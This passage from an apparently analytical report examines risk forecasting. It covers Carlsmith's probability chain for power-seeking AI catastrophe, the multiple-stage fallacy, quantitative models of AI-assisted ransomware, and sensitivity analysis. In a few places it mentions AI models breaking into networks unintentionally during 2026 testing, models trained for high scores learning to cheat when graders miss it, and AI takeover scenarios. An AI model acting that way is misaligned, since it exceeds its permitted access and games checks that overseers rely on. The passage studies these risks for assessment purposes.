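Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But a useful system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many of those in which it would behave badly. For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but he doubted that every company and government would be careful enough to respond.

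He rounded the product to 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total.

### How errors build up along a chain

If a model multiplies the probabilities of six steps, the result is 53% when each step is given 90% and 26% when each is given 80%. Few people could justify choosing 90% over 80% for a step that has never happened, but that choice roughly doubles the final estimate.

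How much the errors matter depends on whether they are in the same direction. Suppose each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities is wrong by ten percentage points. The corrected result is 12% if all five are too low and 1.8% if all five are too high. In 24 of the 32 possible combinations of too high and too low, the errors cancel enough to leave the result between about 3% and 7%. A general tendency toward optimism or pessimism therefore distorts the result more than errors of the same size in mixed directions.

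The chain also leaves out every catastrophe in which one of the premises is false. Carlsmith gives the example of someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimates imply that at least one premise is false in 95% of futures, so adding two points assumes that about 2% of those futures contain a catastrophe of this kind. If 10% of them did, the total risk would be nearly 15%, and most of it would lie outside the model. That seems unlikely, because it is hard to imagine AI systems taking over without most of the premises being true. Carlsmith also deliberately excluded some dangers, including AI that helps the wrong people gain power.

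### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some readers thought 5% was far too low. In the online discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, one reader pointed out that this estimate implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* praises the report's reasoning but calls the number much too low.

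Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a general problem with such chains in a post that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts.

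The 2% forecast could have been reasonable in 2015, since unlikely things do happen. The 25% is harder to defend, because it was meant to be Trump's chance after he had already survived four stages. People who imagine such a world in advance tend to leave too much else about it unchanged. A candidate who keeps surviving probably has some strength that the forecaster missed, and that strength will help at the next stage too.

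Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and five safeguards must all fail before a disaster. Each fails independently with a probability of 90% in a careless world and 30% in a careful one, so its overall chance of failing is 60%. Multiplying five of those gives an 8% chance that all five fail. The correct answer is 30%, because each failure makes it more likely that the world is careless and so raises the chance that the next safeguard fails, from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the five steps needs to use these conditional probabilities instead of 60% each time.

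Arbital lists other causes. People avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so adding stages pushes almost any total toward zero, and a skeptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add them. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had counted as the sixth stage. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

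Carlsmith knew about this objection when he wrote the report, and replied that a short argument may need just as many things to go wrong without listing them. An unexplained estimate of a 50% chance of takeover still depends on assumptions about incentives, testing and how governments would react, but readers can't see them. In the discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and had tried to make the two consistent. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different groups of forecasters.

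*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out the opposite bias, in which a forecaster makes an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80%, its chance is 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, each with the same probability, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. A forecaster who prefers moderate numbers will therefore make whichever outcome they did not break into steps look more likely.

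The fallacy is a good reason to distrust a low total from a long chain of steps, especially when the later probabilities don't seem to account for the earlier steps having happened. But it doesn't show that guessing the total directly would be more accurate. With Carlsmith's list, a critic who thinks 5% is too low can at least say which of the six probabilities to change.

### A ransomware gang in numbers

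Carlsmith estimated all his probabilities by judgment. Newer studies try to base at least some inputs on data. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a score on a test of dangerous ability should be an input to a risk model, whereas companies mostly treat it as the result. A full model would describe each route from the ability to the harm and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. They add that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect how one event's probability depends on another's, which is the mistake in the five-safeguards example.

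Cybercrime is a natural place to start because it already happens often enough to leave records. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a scenario with six components, in which criminals send targeted fake emails to break into one of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine larger models, which range from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. Each uses the same formula:

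yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine models describes criminal gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in a public website or similar system, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The first version of the model assumes that AI gives the gangs no significant help.

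| Input | Best estimate | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Partial counts of criminals, then several assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Estimates of working time and past successes |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.1% to 43% | Judgment about nine steps |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry reports |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Industry survey |

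The result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The damage figures are the closest to measurements. A survey by the security company Sophos put recovery costs at $638,000 for companies of roughly this size. Murray and colleagues still had to estimate the average ransom payment. They arrived at $550,000 by scaling up a lower figure for a typical payment, using a ratio from an earlier year's ransom demands. They then assumed that 30% of victims pay.

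The number of gangs is itself the product of several estimates. The researchers began with about 700 criminals or groups who use ransomware supplied by others, a total they extrapolated from one well-documented network. They assumed that a bit under a third were ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40% of these gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw.

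Nobody publishes reliable counts of failed attacks, so the number of attempts is mostly a guess. Three methods gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. Two of those methods already assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, so they are not independent of the next input.

The model calculates the chance of success step by step, using a standard catalog of hacking tactics. It treats two preparatory steps as certain to succeed. The gang then has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its software, 70% of gaining an administrator's powers, 85% of mapping the network and 65% of reaching other machines. It has a 90% chance of collecting the data, 90% of keeping control of the software, 85% of sending the data out and 80% of encrypting the files. These figures are judgments informed by scattered statistics, and one outside expert reviewed them.

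The table's range for this input comes from multiplying all nine low estimates together and all nine high ones together, so it assumes every error goes in the same direction. Doing the same for the whole formula gives a range of $29,000 to $16 billion a year. The top of that range is impossible because it implies $3.4 billion in ransom payments from this one type of attack, when victims of all ransomware paid about $813 million in 2024.

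Murray and colleagues used the same world total as a check. Their best estimates imply about $20 million in ransoms for these gangs, who make up roughly one in thirty of the people in the business. Scaling that up to everyone in the business gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the real figure. This is useful evidence that the product is not wildly wrong, but it can't confirm the individual steps, since twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total. The check also covers only ransoms, which are a fifth of the modeled damage.

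### Adding AI to the chain

The researchers estimated what AI changes using the Cybench hacking competitions and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how each uncertain input would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each made 50 sets of estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them.

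The benchmark scores are measured, but the link from a score to a gang's success is a guess, and for some inputs a strained one. For example, the researchers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because it includes cryptography problems, though they conceded that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

Human experts did this for only the ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Both groups multiplied their inputs through the same chain, so the differences in inputs alone made their estimates of the total increase in risk differ by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

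In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ranges. This removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average and accounted for part of the apparent drop in risk.

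The main cause of the increase differed across the nine models. In one it was more attackers, and in another it was a higher chance of success. The models leave out what defenders would do with AI and assume criminals can get around a company's safeguards.

All nine risk models begin with a human attacker. That is reasonable for a study of misuse, but it excludes unintended break-ins by AI models during testing, like those of 2026. A company that relied only on these nine would have assigned no risk to such break-ins.

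### Testing a chain before it reaches the end

The final outcome is a poor test of forecasts of a rare catastrophe. If there is no AI takeover by 2070, that result will favor a forecaster who said 5% over one who said 50% by only 0.95 to 0.5, or less than two to one.

Each step that happens can provide more evidence about a forecaster, because the probability they give a whole chain is the product of their conditional probabilities for the steps. Silver gave Trump's first four successes a joint probability of 1 in 16. Someone who had said 80% for each stage would have given them 41%, so the four successes favor that forecast over Silver's by more than six to one. But this is only one chain, and Yudkowsky chose it because it had gone wrong. A fair record would include chains that people picked before knowing how they ended.

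Researchers could also run experiments that compare cybercriminals with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider such experiments the ideal evidence but note that they are expensive, cover only existing systems and are impossible for threats like espionage by a major government. They call their own results illustrative and warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. But their models predict that losses should rise as AI masters the benchmarks. The best Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, so ransomware losses over the next few years will partially test the models, although better defenses could hide an error in them.

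Researchers can examine the premises of Carlsmith's chain separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches them to narrower claims, such as whether AI systems develop goals that conflict with human ones. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the premises, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* More estimates can reveal disagreement, but they can't replace outcomes as a test of accuracy.

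By December 2026, Carlsmith's first two premises look nearly settled, since companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the best of them can break into a well-secured network. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping his other numbers from 2021 gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Silver was in a similar position in March 2016, but he had a market to compare his estimate with. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds within three years, if development continues at full speed, is about five times as high as 9.9%. The expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about a fifth as high, though it covers a shorter period than Carlsmith's.

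The last steps are the hardest to check. Carlsmith's fifth probability applies only after AI systems have sought power and caused more than $1 trillion in damage, so nobody can begin to test it until a disaster that large has happened.

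## What the cases share, and how to test a model for a hidden driving variable

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities may go untested for decades, but most of the other contests have produced at least a partial result.

| Case | Detailed model | Rival | Driving variable | Which did better | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in early 2020 | Global Health Security Index | Estimates based on travel from China | Number of infected travelers | The rival, on the first cases | Fairly firm for first cases, disputed for deaths |
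| Epidemic forecasts | Models with many parameters | Curves with constant transmission | Changes in people's behavior | Neither; combined forecasts did best | Firm that constant transmission fails over months |
| Bank failures | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio | Debt relative to capital | The rival for large banks, the detailed ratio for small ones | Moderate; mostly one crisis |
| National economies | Large econometric models | Autoregressions and "no change" | Expectations | The rival for prices, interest rates and exchange rates | Fairly firm for short forecasts |
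| AI capabilities | Expert panels | Trends in test results | Doubling time | The rival, up to a year ahead | Moderate; few years of data |
| AI timelines | Model with 33 parameters | Models with 8 and 3 | Growth of effective compute | Undecided | Milestones still ahead |
| AI and the economy | Task-by-task estimates | Models of aggregate growth | Share of tasks that still need people | The detailed model so far, but no better than "no change" | Weak; any boom could come late |
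| AI safety frameworks | Capability thresholds | Claim that training for high scores teaches cheating | How reliably graders catch cheating | Thresholds on hacking ability, the claim on unintended break-ins | Moderate, and only for the direction |
| AI catastrophe | Chains of probabilities | A single overall judgment | Whatever makes several steps fail together | Undecided | No outcome yet |

Simple mechanistic models did better than detailed ones on the early spread of COVID-19, on large banks and, less certainly, on the AI break-ins of 2026. In macroeconomics and AI capabilities, naive baselines did better, which is evidence for simplicity but not for any mechanism.

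### When detail hides the driving variable

Detail did the most harm when something was growing exponentially. Neither the official ratings of COVID-19 in January 2020 nor the expert forecasts of AI's time horizon in spring 2026 reflected the growth rate at the time.

A structural break makes predictions worse in a similar way, because a model estimated from a long record keeps applying the old relationship, as happened with the Phillips curve. A shortage of past events also makes predictions worse, as when banks' models relied on data from a few quiet years.

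When there is too little data to estimate the weights, a committee has to choose them, and it tends to favor whatever it can measure, as with the pandemic scores. If the measure then affects how much money people make, they adapt to it, as banks did to their risk weights.

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) turned similar conditions into a score from 0 to 5. A field gets one point for each condition it meets: its relationships change within a few years, models do not transfer between institutions, data are scarce, the recorded outcome is only a rough proxy, and nobody knows the causes well enough to build them into a model. Lukas recommends simple models for fields that score 3 or more and complex ones for fields that score 0 or 1. The scores matched the winning type of model in 13 of 15 fields.

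This result is weaker than it looks. Five of the 15 were fields such as board games and protein structure, where the success of complex models was no surprise. In the others, Lukas could count the simple model as the winner if its accuracy fell less when conditions changed, even if it was still less accurate. In predicting deaths in intensive care, a neural network never scored below 0.740, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lukas still recorded a win for a simple regression, which fell to 0.716. The score would also barely separate the nine cases in the table, since nearly all of them would get 3 or more, including those where the crude model lost.

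### When the crude model loses

Crude models usually failed because something they left out, such as changes in behavior during epidemics or human review in software, interrupted the process they described. A forecaster who expects growth to continue therefore needs some idea of what could stop it and how soon.

A crude model can also describe the right process and still fail because of one wrong number, as Biological Anchors did with the efficiency of algorithms. A model with three parameters has little else to correct such a mistake. Exponential growth helps crude models by making a single variable decisive, but it also magnifies any error in that variable.

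### Why growth rates matter more than levels

Suppose a quantity has to grow by a factor of G to reach some milestone, and it doubles every d months. As in the hardware and coding-uplift forecasts, the wait is

T = d × log₂(G)

Doubling G lengthens the wait by d, because it adds one more doubling, while doubling d doubles the wait. More generally, multiplying d by k has the same effect on the wait as raising G to the power k.

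For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days if the record starts in 2023. The gap between five hours, the longest horizon in January 2026, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 400-fold, or 8.6 doublings. Closing it would take 3.1 years at the faster rate and 4.6 years at the slower one. For the faster rate to take 4.6 years, the gap would have to be about 20 times as large.

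This advantage shrinks as the milestone gets closer. When G is 2, only one doubling remains, and doubling either number doubles the wait. Uncertainty about the level can also be large enough to matter despite the logarithm. After subtracting one, estimates of AI's present coding uplift ranged from 0.04 to 3, which is more than six doublings. A forecaster therefore has to consider both how strongly an input affects the result and how uncertain it is.

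### Measuring which input drives a result

Variance-based sensitivity analysis combines these two considerations. The modeler gives each uncertain input a range of values, runs the model many times with random values from those ranges, and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each input. The first-order index for an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average when Xᵢ is held at one value and everything else varies. The index is high if that average changes a lot across values of Xᵢ. In *sensobol*, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) interpret the index as the share of the variance that would disappear if the modeler could fix Xᵢ.

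Suppose, for example, that forecasters think the doubling time is equally likely to be four or eight months, and that AI is equally likely to need eight or ten more doublings.

| | 8 doublings | 10 doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months | 32 months | 40 months | 36 months |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 64 months | 80 months | 72 months |
| Average | 48 months | 60 months | 54 months |

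The four waits have a variance of 364. The average waits for the two doubling times, 36 and 72, have a variance of 324, so the doubling time has an index of 324/364, or 0.89. The average waits for the two numbers of doublings, 48 and 60, have a variance of 36, which gives an index of 0.10. The doubling time accounts for most of the variance even though the forecasters disagree about it by only a factor of two, while the gap is uncertain by a factor of four (2⁸ or 2¹⁰).

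The remaining 0.01 comes from an interaction, because two extra doublings take longer when each doubling is slow. Interactions can be much larger. If a result is 1 when two coins match and 0 when they differ, knowing one coin reveals nothing about the result, so both first-order indices are zero. The total-order index adds every interaction that involves an input to that input's first-order index, and here it is 1 for each coin. Calculating every interaction separately is impractical for a large model, because ten inputs produce 1,023 terms and the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model would produce more than eight billion.

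Many modelers still change one input at a time and hold the rest at their central values, so they cannot detect interactions between inputs. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues suspect that some avoid the full method because it might show that the model is too uncertain to be of practical use.

Tadepalli applied the full method to whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power or more human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and to become efficient enough at them to do more work with the same computers. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

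Of the six uncertain inputs, growth in efficiency had a first-order index of 0.45, growth in research staff had 0.11, and growth of METR's time horizon had 0.00. Growth in efficiency had a total-order index of 0.76, because learning the other five inputs would remove only 24% of the uncertainty.

If the model is right, the time horizon, the most closely watched trend in AI forecasting, hardly affects the answer to this question, while published estimates of the growth in efficiency differ by a factor of about ten. But the time horizon's index is low partly because METR has measured the trend well. Its growth rate varied by a factor of only 1.5 in the simulations, while the growth rate of efficiency varied by a factor of almost five.

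The same method can show that a detailed index has little effect on the conclusion drawn from it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) rates how much companies could gain by adopting AI and estimates the financial value of doing so. For the American bank Zions Bancorporation, the rating accounted for less than 1% of the variance in that value. Two assumptions accounted for 94%: the price a buyer would eventually pay for the bank relative to its earnings, and the share of the possible gain that the bank would achieve.

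Sensitivity analysis has a serious limitation because it tests only the inputs and ranges that the modeler chooses. Cotra used a single value for algorithmic progress in Biological Anchors, so its sensitivity index would have been zero, even though it caused most of the error in her growth rate. A variable that the modeler leaves out has no index, so sensitivity analysis of an epidemic model with constant transmission could not reveal that fear would change people's behavior.

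### Why more detail can widen the uncertainty

Each new uncertain input also adds uncertainty to the result. Suppose a model multiplies independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. The result's standard deviation is 43% of its average with two inputs, 82% with six, and 117% with ten. With ten inputs, about a third of the variance comes from interactions among them.

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, tested this idea on more than two million artificial models. Uncertainty usually rose as they added parameters, but interactions between parameters mattered more than the number of parameters. They also compared three versions of the basic epidemic model. Adding vaccination to the simplest one barely changed the uncertainty, but adding a choice of vaccination strategies made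 the later part of the forecast much less certain.

Their most practical example is a model of buried nuclear waste that follows a leak through a protective barrier and the surrounding rock to people's drinking water. Only one input matters at the first stage, but six matter at the last, and the uncertainty jumps when the leak reaches the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the barrier instead of the dose people receive. AI companies could defend capability thresholds in a similar way, since a model's abilities are easier to estimate than the harm that might follow.

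A wider range is not necessarily worse, though. To estimate how much water a crop needs, modelers can choose from about 50 equations for evaporation, and the estimates from two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. Using only one equation narrows the range only by ignoring the possibility that another is right. Puy and colleagues studied models with no outcomes to check against, so they measured uncertainty, not accuracy. They present their work as an argument for responsible modeling, not for simplicity in general.

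### What a simple model gives up

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that biologists cannot maximize generality, realism and precision in the same model. He thought a model that tried to reproduce nature in full might need 100 equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure, and nobody could interpret the solution. A model of one fishery can be realistic and precise but will not apply elsewhere. Equations in the style of physics can be general and precise but unrealistic. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only, for example, that one quantity would be larger than another. The claim that training for high scores teaches cheating is imprecise in the same way.

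The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the trade-off is not necessary, because modelers cannot always change one of the three qualities without changing another. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins, who had based his argument on the complexity of living things and the limits of the people who study them. For forecasting, it is enough that the trade-off holds in practice, as it does for an institution with little data and a deadline.

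Levins also explained why a few numbers can sometimes replace hundreds. Many details affect an outcome only through one higher-level quantity, which he called a sufficient parameter. The transmission rate in an epidemic, for example, combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. But you can't tell from the combined rate alone whether masks or fewer meetings would lower it more, which is one reason health officials still want detailed models.

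Levins compared several models that shared one assumption but simplified the rest differently, to check that a conclusion did not depend on a particular simplification. If the models agreed, he trusted the result more. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". But the models have to be independent. Kwa derived the 8-parameter AI timeline model from the 33-parameter one, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

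### Choosing the winner afterwards

The most serious objection to the case for crude models is hindsight. Forecasters publish many crude models, each built around a different variable, and people remember the one that worked. If 20 crude models each have an independent 10% chance of beating the detailed model by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A critic can then present that model as proof that the institution missed something obvious. Even if that model has only three parameters, choosing it from a long list after the event is a form of fitting to the data.

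Some of the nine cases are more vulnerable to this objection than others. The Wuhan estimate, American limits on bank leverage and early research on reward hacking all came before the events that tested them. But most of the argument that border control was the variable missing from the pandemic scores came after the deaths. The table's driving variables for AI timelines and the economy are still guesses.

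The choice of cases has the same problem. After the United States did badly, critics were bound to focus on an index that had ranked it first. They would have paid much less attention to an index that worked as intended.

Hindsight helps detailed models too, because their owners keep revising them, as the makers of the Global Health Security Index did. Puy and colleagues compare this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires first and then draws the target around the bullet hole. A larger model has more parts to revise in this way, but hindsight is a reason to distrust both kinds of model until they have been tested on events their makers had not seen.

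### Tests to fix in advance

Earthquake researchers have run contests that largely avoid this problem. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* sets out rules under which each team states how many earthquakes it expects for every combination of place, time and size. Teams may not adjust their models to fit the test data. Every model is scored, so the record includes the ones that predicted poorly.

Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that the best forecast in a contest to predict California earthquakes came from smoothing the locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones. This method is close to a naive baseline, because it mostly assumes that earthquakes will happen where they have happened before. Over the next five years, it also outperformed two US Geological Survey models.

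AI forecasters could likewise start by requiring a model to beat a naive baseline, but they would have to specify the baseline exactly. Extending METR's trend for one year multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 if the record starts in 2019 and by 6.9 if it starts in 2023, so a model could beat one baseline and lose to the other.

Lukas proposes a similar test, in which an institution adopts a complex model only if it does significantly better than a simple one on data from changed conditions. This rule is sensible for forecasts but would be too strict for a model used mainly to compare policies.

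A modeler can also test a detailed model by simplifying it. *Towards the systematic simplification of mechanistic models* (Cox, Gibbons and colleagues, 2006) did this with a model of how plants absorb radioactive cesium from soil. The model calculated 17 intermediate quantities, such as how much cesium sticks to clay. The researchers replaced each quantity in turn with its average value, and kept it if the error more than doubled. That left ten candidates for removal, which gave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions of the model.

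Cox and colleagues refitted every version to the original data and used standard criteria to select two reduced models, one of which ignored the soil's acidity. Both predicted a separate set of data better than the full model did. If the researchers had instead chosen the version that best predicted the separate data, some of its success would have been luck. Their method can identify needless detail, and the quantities they could not remove are good candidates for the driving variable, but it cannot find a variable that was never in the model.

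To test a model for a hidden driving variable, forecasters need to register the variable before the outcome is known, along with how they will measure it and what result would count against them. Tadepalli's model nearly provides such a prediction. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. If researchers measured efficiency growth at the leading companies and found it to be in the slowest fifth, a lasting acceleration without more computing power or staff would be strong evidence against the model.

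Testing the claim about cheating would take more cooperation from companies. A company could tell an outside evaluator how often its graders miss cheating, before anyone measures how often its next model cheats. If several companies did this, the evaluator could check whether the companies with the weakest graders produced the models that cheated most.
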